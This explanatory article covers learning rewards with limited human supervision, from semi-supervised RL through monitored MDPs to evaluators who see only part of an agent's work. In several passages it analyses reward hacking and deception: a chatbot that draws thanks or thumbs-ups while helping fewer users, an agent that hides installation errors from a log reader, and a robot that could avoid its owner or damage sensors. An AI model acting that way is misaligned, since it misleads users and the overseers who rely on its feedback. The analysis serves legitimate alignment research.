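# Learning rewards from limited human supervision when the reward depends on hidden states such as a user's emotions

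## Why the reward is often missing outside the laboratory

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what happens, and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it did. Over many attempts it shifts toward actions that bring more reward. In a video game, the game's score can serve as the reward. A robot that tidies kitchens and a chatbot that talks to upset people have no such score. Their reward depends on facts that nobody records, such as where an object lies or how a person feels. People can supply the reward in a few places, usually a laboratory or a supervised trial, but the agent must then act in many places where they can't. Since 2016 researchers have called this problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

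A customer might write to an energy company's support chatbot about a bill she cannot pay. The company wants the bill sorted out and the customer less worried a week later, but nobody there sees whether that happens. The log contains only what she typed, how long she stayed and perhaps a thumbs-up.

### States, actions and rewards

The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: here, the conversation so far, the customer's account and her frame of mind. Each reply is an action. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ is the rule that scores each state and action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected sum of rewards from a starting state $s_0$ to a final step $T$:

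$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

An episode is one run from start to finish, and one of Murphy's examples is a conversation with a chatbot. Suppose the company sets the reward to 0 at every turn and then, a week after the last turn, adds 1 if the customer is better off and 0 if she isn't. The expected sum of rewards is then the probability that she ends up better off, and the best policy maximizes that probability. The problem is easy to state, but the company has no way to know whether the final reward should be 1 or 0.

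The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees the state in an MDP, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it gets only an observation, which may be noisy or incomplete. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could come from many locations. A customer's "fine, thanks" is similarly ambiguous, because she may be relieved or may have given up.

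An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state given everything observed so far, and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the chatbot helps half of all customers. Of those it helped, 90% write "thanks", and of those it did not help, 60% still do so out of politeness. After a "thanks", the probability that the chatbot helped is $0.45/(0.45+0.30)=0.6$, which the company could use as the missing reward for that conversation. But the company can only learn the 90% and 60% rates by finding out, for at least some customers, whether the chatbot helped.

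A chatbot whose reward depends on the user's emotions has a harder problem than the textbook case of partial observability, in which the agent still receives its reward. A maze robot that cannot see the exit, for example, is still rewarded on reaching it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) notes that most reinforcement learning systems assume the agent experiences its reward directly, even when it sees only part of the rest of the world. The paper adds that an equivalent reward defined purely in terms of actions and observations always exists in theory, but in practice it often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use.

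The usual remedy is to learn the reward from people. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out that Atari games come with a score, whereas answering emails or running a business does not. In their scheme, a user gives feedback on the agent's behavior, a reward model (a learned function that predicts the reward from what can be observed) is trained on that feedback, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. The user does not have to judge every interaction, which would rarely be feasible with algorithms that can need weeks of real time to learn one Atari game. The scheme assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption seems safe for a tidied room but much less safe for the chatbot, because the outcome comes a week later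 and is partly in another person's mind, where a supervisor reading the transcript can't see it.

A reward model also works best on situations like those in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones where the model is used, and the agent's own training can cause it. Suppose the company fits a reward model to last year's conversations and trains the chatbot against it. The chatbot's replies change, and soon the model is scoring replies unlike any in its data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this problem statistically. A reward model fitted to the old policy's outputs is an inconsistent estimate for the new policy, meaning that it would not converge to the right answer even with more data of the old kind. Periodically refitting the model, with extra weight on the old examples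 that the new policy would be more likely to produce, improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

### An unrecorded fact and an unreadable feeling

In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) give examples in which a reward may depend on object positions the robot hasn't been told or on a user's emotions. They treat these as instances of the same difficulty, which is reasonable for their purposes, but the two cases differ once someone tries to supply the missing reward.

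The position of a cup is an external fact that a sensor could record. In a laboratory, ceiling cameras can track a marker on the cup and measure its position to within a small error. This measurement is missing in ordinary kitchens only because nobody has installed the cameras, and a bigger budget would put them in more kitchens. If researchers train a model to guess the position from the robot's own camera, they can check its guesses against the ceiling cameras' measurements.

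The customer's worry is different because no sensor measures it directly. A wrist strap records her pulse, a camera records her face, and a questionnaire records her answers. Each of these is a proxy signal, an observable stand-in for the hidden state, and someone has to make the case that it tracks that state. Bringing the customer into a laboratory gives the company more proxies, and perhaps better ones, but still no direct measurement of her worry. The ground truth, meaning the best available assessment of the real reward, might be a careful interview a week later, but that is also only a self-report. If customers tend to tell interviewers they feel better than they do, the labels will be biased, and more interviews of the same kind won't remove the bias.

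The chatbot's reward depends on whether the customer has paid her bill and whether she has stopped worrying, but the company's records only cover the payment.

According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn from signals in the environment, such as resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results, and not from human ratings alone. This seems right when the goal is itself measurable. But their proposal also includes human feedback about the consequences of an action, such as how you feel after a workout, which is a report about an internal state. The proposal therefore reduces the number of cases in which someone has to ask people how they feel, but it doesn't solve the hard cases, where the reward still depends on such reports.

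### Why people can supply the reward only in a few settings

A setting is labeled if someone can measure the reward there and give it to the agent, and unlabeled if the agent gathers experience there without any reward. Finn and colleagues think measurement is practical in a small number of instrumented training scenarios, in laboratories, or with a human teacher present, but quickly becomes impractical once an agent is working in varied real-world settings. Instruments are the obvious constraint for robots, but staff time matters more for the chatbot. If the company handles 100,000 conversations a month and a follow-up interview takes fifteen minutes, interviewing everyone would take 25,000 hours of staff time each month, while interviewing 200 customers would take 50 hours.

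The need for consent further limits the data that can be collected. Volunteers in a study can agree to have their faces filmed and to take a phone call the following week, but someone who came to sort out a bill has agreed to neither. Customers who would agree may also feel differently about the company from those who would refuse, and those feelings are what the data is meant to measure.

Experimenters can also decide what the person wants, which a deployed system cannot do. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built a telephone service with information on about 150 restaurants in Cambridge. Developers of such systems typically pay people to call with a set task, such as finding an expensive English restaurant and getting its phone number and address. Because the developers wrote the task, a program can check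 whether the call achieved it. Su and colleagues gave each successful call 20 points and subtracted one point per turn from every call, so a six-turn call scored 14 if it succeeded and −6 if it failed.

Even when the goal is known, the program's label can conflict with the caller's. In an example from Su and colleagues, the caller gets the restaurant and the phone number, never asks for the address, and hangs up satisfied. The program labels the call a failure while the caller considers it a success, a difference of 20 points. Some of the same researchers had earlier kept only the calls on which both labels agreed, but that discards data and still requires knowing the goal. With real callers the goal is generally unknown, so the program has nothing to check the call against. Ratings don't solve the problem either. Su and colleagues report that paid callers frequently rate inaccurately and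 that real users are often unwilling to stay on the line to rate. To reduce the number of ratings needed, their system asked for one only when its reward model was uncertain.

An experimenter at the energy company could give a volunteer the task "get this bill moved to next month" and check the account afterwards. But the experimenter cannot give the volunteer a real debt, or the relief of being rid of it. Assigning tasks therefore makes labels easy to obtain only for the part of the reward that was already in the company's records.

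### How the problem took shape in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, credits much of its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning to an informal essay that Paul Christiano, one of its co-authors, wrote earlier that year. The paper's recurring example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot can confirm that the office is clean only through imperfect perception, a problem the paper calls "partially observed goals". If its designers therefore reward it for seeing few messes, it can score well by closing its eyes.

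Elsewhere in the paper, Amodei and colleagues consider a better objective: how happy the user would be with the robot's work after spending a few hours inspecting it. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These checks do not perfectly track what the user would think after a full inspection. In the paper's formulation, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or time steps, either at random or on request, but researchers judge its performance on all of them. The agent could ignore the episodes without a visible reward, but the authors expect that this would make learning very slow. The challenge is to learn almost as fast as if the agent saw its reward on every episode.

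On their account, an important part of the work is finding proxies that predict the reward and learning the conditions under which they hold. For the chatbot, the conditions are the difficult part. A customer who does not write again within a week may well have had her problem solved if she was asking about a misprinted address, but she may have given up if she was refused a payment plan.

In December 2016 Finn and colleagues stated the problem more formally. They consider a distribution of MDPs that share one reward function but differ in their circumstances. For an autonomous car, the labeled MDPs might be closed test courses and the unlabeled ones public roads. The agent can gather experience in both but can observe the reward only in the labeled ones, and it must learn a policy that earns high reward across the entire distribution. Even unlimited labeled experience is not enough on its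 own, because it comes from too few settings. Finn and colleagues confine the labels to particular settings instead of scattering them among the agent's ordinary episodes, as Amodei and colleagues do. This is much closer to the situation of a company that can study volunteers but not customers.

Finn and colleagues also assume that the labeled and unlabeled settings come from the same distribution, which is the assumption most likely to fail for a chatbot. Paid volunteers with invented debts are not a random sample of people with real debts. The researchers did not test the emotional case they mention. They tested four simulated robot tasks, none involving a user, and their algorithm did better than a policy trained only in the labeled settings.

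Animals learn throughout their lives without a supervisor, apparently because evolution equipped them with rewards that are always measurable, such as hunger, pain and survival. Finn and colleagues consider whether an agent could likewise be given a high-level reward and left to work out the rest, which would be an objection to learning rewards from limited supervision. They answer that most reinforcement learning methods do not work with rewards so sparse and remote, and that most of the field's successes came in domains with detailed external feedback, such as a game score. Their answer concerns methods as of 2016, and better learning from sparse rewards would weaken it.

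An animal's nervous system has direct access to the animal's hunger, but a chatbot has no such access to a customer's relief, because that emotion belongs to someone else. This difference does not depend on how advanced the technology is. The company running the chatbot could build in a reward that it can always measure, such as whether the customer renews her contract, but the chatbot would then learn to secure renewals, whether or not she felt relieved.

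### Three questions for any learned reward

Researchers can test whether a model learns the reward in settings where the reward is visible. For the cup, they can compare the model's guesses with what the ceiling cameras record. For the customer, they can compare its predictions with what she says in the interview, but they must check separately how far the interview can be trusted, because a model could predict her answers well and still be wrong about how she felt.

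A reward model that predicts what volunteers say in interviews may still fail on customers who never volunteered, on complaints that did not come up in the trial, or on replies the chatbot was not yet giving when the company collected its data. Testing for these failures requires ground truth from at least some of the settings that normally have none.

A proxy reward that was accurate before training may stop being accurate during it, because the agent searches for whatever raises its score. Amodei and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. In the earlier example, a "thanks" is worth 0.6 and, by the same calculation, its absence is worth 0.2. The average score is 0.50, which matches the half of customers whom the chatbot really helps. If the chatbot learns to end on a line that draws a "thanks"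 from 90% of customers, whether or not it helped them, the average score rises to 0.56, but the chatbot still helps only half. Something similar happens with real reward models. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger, "gold-standard" one. Because they measured performance with another model, their result shows that the two models' scores diverge under optimization, but only people can report how the same optimization affects their feelings.

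## Theory of rewards that are visible only some of the time

In the simplest formal model, from Amodei and colleagues, the agent sees its score on a small, random fraction of episodes, perhaps 1 in 100. Because the selection is random, the scored episodes are an unbiased sample of all episodes. An agent that ignored the unscored episodes would still learn the right policy, but it would need about 100 times as many episodes as an agent that saw every score.

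Unscored episodes can reduce that number because they still show what each action leads to. A chatbot can learn from unscored transcripts that customers who hear about a payment plan usually ask about interest. It then needs interviews only to find out how those customers feel at the end.

The agent can instead choose which scores to ask for, as the restaurant telephone service of Su and colleagues did. This saves effort, but the scored episodes are no longer a fair sample. For example, if a chatbot asks only about conversations that are hard to judge, the average score it collects is a poor guide to how the average customer fared.

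Christiano's 2016 essay suggests a single cost for comparing methods:

$$N+1000F$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes and $F$ is the number of episodes with feedback. An energy company that trains its chatbot on 100,000 conversations and interviews 200 customers has a cost of 300,000. A method that reached the same quality with 50 interviews would have a lower cost if it used fewer than 250,000 conversations.

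The factor of 1,000 makes sense if an unscored episode uses only computer time. But every unscored chatbot conversation involves a real customer, and $N+1000F$ gives the same weight to a conversation that solves the customer's problem as to one that makes it worse.

### Paying a fee to see the reward

Active reinforcement learning puts the cost of feedback and the quality of the agent's behavior into one sum. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, define it as an ordinary decision process with a query cost $c$. At each step the agent picks an action $a_t$ and also sets a switch $i_t$. If $i_t=1$, it pays $c$ and sees the reward for that action, and if $i_t=0$, it pays nothing and sees nothing. Its total return is

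$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(R(s_t,a_t)-i_t c\bigr)$$

Rewards count toward the agent's total even when it did not request to see them. For example, a chatbot that upsets a customer loses reward whether or not anyone phones her afterwards to ask how she felt.

Schulze and Evans illustrate the problem with a medical trial of two cheap treatments, in which doctors charge £5,000 per patient to judge whether the treatment worked. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point one more evaluation is not worth £5,000, but a standard learning algorithm has no way to account for that fee. The difficult cases are those with intermediate fees. The agent should never pay a very high fee and should act on its prior knowledge instead, but it can always pay a tiny one, which makes the problem ordinary reinforcement learning.

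*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2016 workshop) analyzes the simplest such case, the multi-armed bandit. It has one state and $K$ actions, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. When the number of rounds is known in advance, the best strategy is to pay to see the reward in the early rounds and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't pay in one round enters the next with the same information and fewer rounds in which to use it, so it has no more reason to pay than before.

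Theorists measure how much the fee slows learning by regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best arm, plus any fees it pays. Over $n$ rounds, worst-case regret grows in proportion to $n^{1/2}$ in an ordinary bandit and to $n^{2/3}$ when the agent must pay to see rewards. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 against 10,000. The gap arises because trying a slightly worse arm loses almost no reward in an ordinary bandit, whereas in the active version the agent pays the full fee for every observation, however close the arms are.

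It is also hard to decide when to stop observing rewards. One more observation rarely changes which arm looks best, so an agent that considers only the next observation will value it at close to zero and stop too soon. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many observations in a row would be needed to change the agent's choice, multiplies that number by the fee per observation, and compares the result with the expected loss from committing to the current choice. In their tests, the rule never quite beat the best competing method at a given fee, but its performance suffered less when the fee changed.

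When a task has several steps, the agent must also decide at which steps to query the reward. Schulze and Evans describe a chain of states with a single choice at the end. The agent passes through the earlier states whatever it does, so their rewards cannot affect its decision and it should query only the rewards of the final choice. If the choice comes at the start and each branch leads through different states, all the later rewards can affect the decision. For example, if a company's chatbot must open every conversation with the same legal notice, the company should pay for interviews that compare the replies the chatbot can choose between, not for interviews about the notice.

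Most standard exploration methods fail here. Many rely on optimism, meaning that the agent gives unfamiliar actions a high estimated value, tries them, and lowers the estimate if the reward is lower than expected. But an optimistic agent plans as though its estimates were correct, so it has no reason to give up $c$ to see the reward. Methods that learn the value of each action by trial and error have a similar problem, because taking an action and seeing its reward always scores $c$ less than taking the same action without seeing it.

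Schulze and Evans remedy this by simulating possible futures, including ones in which the agent uses information it gave up some reward to get. On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, their algorithm earned 60.2 on average, against 55.7 for a simple rule that gets this information on the first few visits to each state and action. On the hardest problem they report, which had ten states and 50 episodes, the algorithm earned only 32.9, against 42.9 for the simple rule. It had the same number of simulations as before to cover a vastly larger set of possible futures. Planning ahead for information can help, but it takes a lot of computation even in problems with ten states.

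Krueger and colleagues give conversation as an example of a task whose reward people understand through concepts such as "enjoyment". But their model assumes that the agent sees a reward immediately after requesting it, whereas the energy company waits a week for its interview. The model also assumes that every request succeeds, although a customer may not answer the phone.

### Monitored decision processes

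Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption that an agent can always buy a look. Their model, the Mon-MDP, has two linked processes. The environment is the task itself, and the monitor decides when the agent sees its reward. Each has its own states, actions, transition rule and rewards. The energy company's chatbot would fit the model like this:

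| | Environment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s^E$: the conversation so far and the customer's account | $s^M$: whether an interviewer is free and the customer has agreed to a call |
| Action | $a^E$: the chatbot's reply | $a^M$: request an interview, or don't |
| What the next state depends on | the environment's state and action | the states and actions of both processes |
| Reward | $r^E$: 1 if the customer is better off a week later, otherwise 0 | $r^M$: minus the cost of an interview |

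The monitor's next state depends on both processes because the agent's ordinary actions can affect whether it gets feedback. For example, a curt reply may lead a customer to withdraw her consent to a call.

The agent never receives $r^E$ directly. It receives

$$\hat r^E_t\sim\mathcal{M}(r^E_t,s^M_t,a^M_t)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the monitor function. The value of $\hat r^E_t$ is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the reward is unobservable. The agent's goal is still to maximize the expected value of

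$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^E_t+r^M_t\right)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. The sum includes every true environment reward $r^E$, even those the agent saw only as $\bot$.

The symbol $\bot$ means that the reward was not observed, which is different from a reward of 0. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody scolds it, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner had been watching. A robot that recorded $\bot$ as 0 would rate an unseen spill above a seen one, and could learn to avoid its owner or to damage the sensors.

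The earlier models are special cases of the Mon-MDP. A Mon-MDP with a single monitor state, no monitor penalty and every reward visible is an ordinary MDP. If the monitor shows rewards at random, the Mon-MDP becomes the model with random labels. If the only monitor action is to ask for the reward, with a fixed penalty for asking, it becomes active reinforcement learning.

Mon-MDPs also differ from problems with sparse rewards, where nearly every step earns 0. The agent sees each of those zeros and learns that the step earned nothing, but when it sees $\bot$, it does not learn what the step earned.

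In a Mon-MDP, the agent sees the environment state and the monitor state but may not see the reward, which is the reverse of a partially observable MDP. The worried customer presents both problems, since the chatbot sees neither her state of mind nor the score that depends on it. A designer could model her case as a Mon-MDP by treating the transcript and the account as the whole state and her feelings as random variation in the reward. That works only if her mood affects nothing except the score. If anger that doesn't show in the transcript also changes how she answers the next question, the visible state leaves out something that affects what happens next, and the theory's guarantees don't apply.

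### The coin and the button

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a small example to show why optimism fails when an agent can't always see its rewards. The agent starts in the second cell from the left in a corridor with a small coin in the leftmost cell and a large coin in the rightmost. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. It earns the coin's value either way, so the best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button.

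Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1, the large coin is worth 1, and pressing the button subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. The large coin is four moves further away than the small one, and each move of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, so at the start the large coin is worth $0.9^4\approx0.66$. An optimistic agent knows none of this and initially estimates that each coin is worth 5.

If every reward were visible, optimism would work well. The agent would take the nearer coin, see a reward of 0.1, lower its estimate and try elsewhere until it found the large coin.

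With the button in place, the agent compares three plans. It estimates a value of 5 for taking the small coin without pushing the button, $5\times0.66=3.3$ for the large coin without the button, and 2.3 for the large coin with the button. It goes left and collects the small coin, but observes only $\bot$, so its estimate stays at 5 and it goes left again in the next episode. It can repeat this forever, earning 0.1 each time.

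Looking at each coin once would earn the agent about 1.4 less reward than taking the small coin on both occasions. The agent would then earn about 0.56 more in every later episode, making up the loss within three. An optimistic agent never does this, because its estimate for the small coin is already higher than any coin's true value.

Filling in the missing rewards with a reward model doesn't necessarily help, because the model can learn what the coins are worth only from rewards the agent has seen. Extra visible rewards don't necessarily help either. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell has a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

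### Exploring without relying on the reward

Their alternative is to decide where to explore without using reward estimates at all. The agent counts how often it has tried each combination of state and action, and in a Mon-MDP these combinations include the monitor. "At the small coin with the button on" therefore has a separate count from "at the small coin with the button off". At each step $t$ the agent finds the combination with the lowest count, $N_{\min}$, and computes

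$$\beta_t=\frac{\log t}{N_{\min}}$$

If $\beta_t$ is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for that neglected combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. In the corridor, the combinations with the button on would soon have the lowest counts, so the agent would push the button and learn what both coins are worth.

The agent learns a separate value function for each possible target so that it can find its way to a neglected combination. It trains each function on a made-up reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. The agent can always see this reward, so exploration still works when the monitor hides the real one.

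Because $\log t$ grows slowly, the share of time spent exploring shrinks toward zero, but the agent never stops visiting any combination. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent's behavior therefore converges to the best policy if the agent can get from any combination to any other and each reward is visible under at least some conditions.

They tested the rule in eight small worlds with several kinds of monitor. One hid half of the nonzero rewards at random, another penalized the agent 0.2 for each look, and a third showed rewards only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. Across 100 runs of each problem, their rule was the only one of six exploration methods to reach the best policy in the great majority of runs. Its advantage was not statistically significant in River Swim, a world where a current pushes the agent backward.

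This exploration is too thorough for most real services. With the researchers' threshold of 0.01, the agent is still exploring at step 40,000 unless it has tried every combination about 1,060 times. In one 40,000-step run on River Swim, the least-tried combination had 374 visits, so the agent was still exploring although it had already learned the best policy. In a grid of a few dozen cells, this takes only computer time. A chatbot that followed the same rule would give distressed customers every reply in its repertoire, including cruel ones, hundreds of times.

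### When some rewards can never be seen

The convergence proof requires every reward to be visible at least occasionally. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition too strict for real tasks, because sensors cover only part of a building and a supervisor may never be available in the evening.

The theory sorts problems by what an agent could learn if it explored forever. Even then, the agent could not distinguish between reward functions that differ only in rewards the monitor never shows. A problem is solvable if at least one policy is best under all the reward functions that the agent cannot rule out. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and the agent can never know whether it has found the best policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) calls the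 extreme case hopeless, where every policy is best under some reward function that the agent cannot rule out. A task whose rewards are never visible is one example.

The energy company's problem is solvable if interviewers can reach at least some customers after every kind of reply in every kind of case. It is unsolvable if customers who were refused a payment plan never take the call, because the chatbot then cannot learn which way of refusing leaves them least worried. If there are no interviews at all, the problem is hopeless. Kazemipour and colleagues apply a stricter test, under which a single reward that is never visible makes a problem unsolvable. By the definition above, a hidden reward does not affect whether the problem is solvable if it comes from a step that the agent takes under every policy, such as the compulsory legal notice.

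For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues replace the goal of finding the best policy with that of finding a minimax-optimal one, which does best when every reward that can never be seen is assumed to be as low as possible. In their example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something whose value it never learns, which may be a second snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The minimax-optimal agent takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

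Their algorithm builds a statistical model of the environment and the monitor and plans with it. It relies on interval estimation, which means keeping a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and planning with the top of the range. In the basic method, the agent adds a bonus to the average reward $\bar R(s,a)$ it has seen:

$$\bar R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, which shrinks as the number of tries $N(s,a)$ grows.

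The algorithm uses this idea for two purposes, in separate episodes. In "optimize" episodes the agent pursues reward. It is optimistic about rewards it has seen at least once, but assigns the lowest possible value to any it has never seen. This alone would stop the agent from investigating rewards that are merely hard to see, so the algorithm also runs "observe" episodes, in which the agent earns an artificial reward for trying to reveal something it has never seen. The artificial reward includes an upper estimate of the chance that the monitor will show the real one. After $n$ failed attempts that estimate is $1-e^{-b/n}$, where $b$ is a constant. With $b=3$ it is 0.95 after one failure, about 0.10 after 30 and about 0.01 after 300, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear. Observe episodes also become rarer, because the number allowed grows only with the logarithm of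 the total number of episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent is close to minimax-optimal at all but a bounded number of steps. The bound is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance that the monitor shows a given reward. If $\rho$ falls from 1 to 1/20, the bound becomes 20 times as large. They show in a simpler setting that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $1/\rho$. The bound is not a practical estimate of training time, because it also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is ten billion at the discount factor of 0.99 used in their experiments.

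In practice the algorithm was much faster than the bound suggests. On the 48 benchmarks built for the count-based method of Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, it did better than that method on 43 and about as well on the other five. In another test, some cells carried a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, while the older method kept entering them. Part of that difference comes from the initial estimates, since the older method also converges in such cases if it starts with pessimistic ones. The new algorithm's settings were tuned by hand for each environment, which a company could not do if it had no rewards to tune against.

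Worst-case planning helps when the agent can choose between a reward it has seen and one it hasn't, but it gives little guidance when the agent has seen none of the rewards it is choosing between. If nobody ever interviews customers who were refused a payment plan, the algorithm assigns the same minimum score to every way of refusing them, and a kind refusal rates no higher than a rude one unless it leads to a state where the reward is visible. Finn and colleagues' split between labeled and unlabeled settings has this form, because no reward is ever visible in an unlabeled setting. Their problem is unsolvable if it is treated as a table with a separate entry for each state.

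To do better, the agent has to assume that situations resemble one another, so that a reward seen in one is evidence about the reward in another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling make this assumption by using neural networks. They report near-optimal behavior in some problems that are unsolvable in tabular form, but also cases where the networks extrapolate wrongly.

### What the proofs assume about a visible reward

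All of these guarantees assume a truthful monitor, one that shows the agent either the exact environment reward or $\bot$. Without a condition like this, the problem has no solution, since a monitor could show 0 every time. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that human mistakes and faulty instruments can make rewards imperfect, and their definition allows for this, but the convergence proofs do not. Small random errors are probably harmless because they cancel out when the agent averages many observations, but consistent errors, such as the bias in customers' self-reports, remain.

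Honest answers can still mislead the agent about the average reward if a customer's feelings affect whether she answers. Suppose a reply leaves half of customers better off, and 80% of those take the follow-up call but only 20% of the others do. The interviewers then record 40 successes and 10 failures for every 100 customers. An agent that averages the visible rewards therefore estimates 0.8, although the true average is 0.5. The monitor still counts as truthful because each visible reward is correct. This bias does not arise when the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, as with a coin in a corridor. It is hard to avoid with people because two customers with identical transcripts can feel differently.

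The model also assumes that monitoring affects only what the agent sees, never the environment reward. A ceiling camera meets this condition, since filming a cup doesn't move it. A phone interview about an unpaid bill may violate it, because the call can worry a customer who had stopped thinking about her debt or reassure one who felt ignored. The company would then learn how customers feel after a reply and a phone call, while most customers get only the reply.

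## Theory of signals that stand in for a hidden state

The convergence proofs for monitored decision processes assume truthful rewards, but a person who rates a chatbot sees only part of what happened and rewards whatever looks good. Collecting more ratings doesn't average out the resulting errors, because training pushes the agent toward behavior that people overrate.

### Rewarding what looks good

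*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. An evaluator picks the better of two attempts by the agent, and a reward model learns from many such choices.

Let $\vec s$ be the sequence of states in one attempt and $G(\vec s)$ its return, the discounted sum of its rewards. In the standard model of an evaluator who is sensible but makes mistakes, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that she prefers $\vec s$ to $\vec s'$ is

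$$\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(G(\vec s)-G(\vec s'))\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the better attempt. With $\beta=1$, an attempt worth one point more wins 73% of the time. Each percentage corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so enough comparisons determine every return up to an added constant, and a constant doesn't change which policy is best. An evaluator who sees everything therefore gives the training process all the information it needs.

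To model an evaluator who doesn't see everything, Lang and colleagues add an observation kernel $P_O(o\mid s)$, the probability that she sees $o$ when the state is $s$, and a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$, the probability she gives to each sequence of states after seeing the observations $\vec o$. She now compares expected returns under her belief. Suppose the training process treats her choices as if she had seen everything. It then learns

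$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\mathbb{E}_{\vec o\sim P_{\vec O}(\cdot\mid\vec s)}\Bigl[\sum_{\vec s'}B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s')\Bigr]$$

and the agent maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the attempts that policy $\pi$ produces. The true objective $J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$. In other words, $J$ measures how good the agent's behavior is and $J_{\text{obs}}$ measures how good it looks to the evaluator.

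In one example, an agent installs graphics software and the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can suppress error messages during installation. When the log contains nothing about the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, hiding errors gets a higher score than showing them, so the agent learns to hide them. In a small simulation, the learned behavior switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

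An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed reporting, which produces pages of output that the evaluator would rather not read. If she takes the missing trace to mean that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to turn on detailed reporting.

### A calibrated estimator that ranks the worse policy first

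An estimator can be correct when a company builds it and still fail in this way. Suppose that a chatbot in the lab helps 70% of users, and that the company knows which ones. Of the users it helped, 80% press thumbs-up, and of the others, 20% do. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{helped}\mid\text{thumbs-up})=\frac{0.56}{0.56+0.06}\approx0.903$$

$$P(\text{helped}\mid\text{no thumbs-up})=\frac{0.14}{0.14+0.24}\approx0.368$$

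The company uses these two numbers as the reward for each conversation, roughly 0.90 if the user presses the button and 0.37 if not. In the lab 62% of users press it, so the average reward is $0.62\times0.903+0.38\times0.368\approx0.70$, which matches the share of users the chatbot helps. Checking the estimator against the lab data would therefore reveal no error.

Training then finds a flattering policy. It helps only 30% of users, but 95% press thumbs-up whether it helped them or not. The estimator gives this policy

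$$0.95\times0.903+0.05\times0.368\approx0.88$$

and ranks it above the lab policy. In the earlier example of a chatbot that learned to draw a "thanks", the score rose while the share of customers it helped stayed the same. Here the score rises while that share falls by more than half.

The estimator fails because it relies on helped and unhelped users pressing the button at different rates, and the flattering policy has removed that difference. The chatbot helped 30% of the users who pressed the button and 30% of those who didn't, so a press no longer indicates whether a user was helped.

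An attentive company might notice that something has changed if 95% of users give a thumbs-up, because at the lab's rates even a chatbot that helped everyone would get one from only 80%. But a milder flatterer that gets a thumbs-up from 75% of users, whether or not it helped them, would score 0.77 and still beat the lab policy. The lab figures predict the same thumbs-up rate for a chatbot that helps 92% of users, so the rate alone would wrongly suggest that the flatterer was helping most of them.

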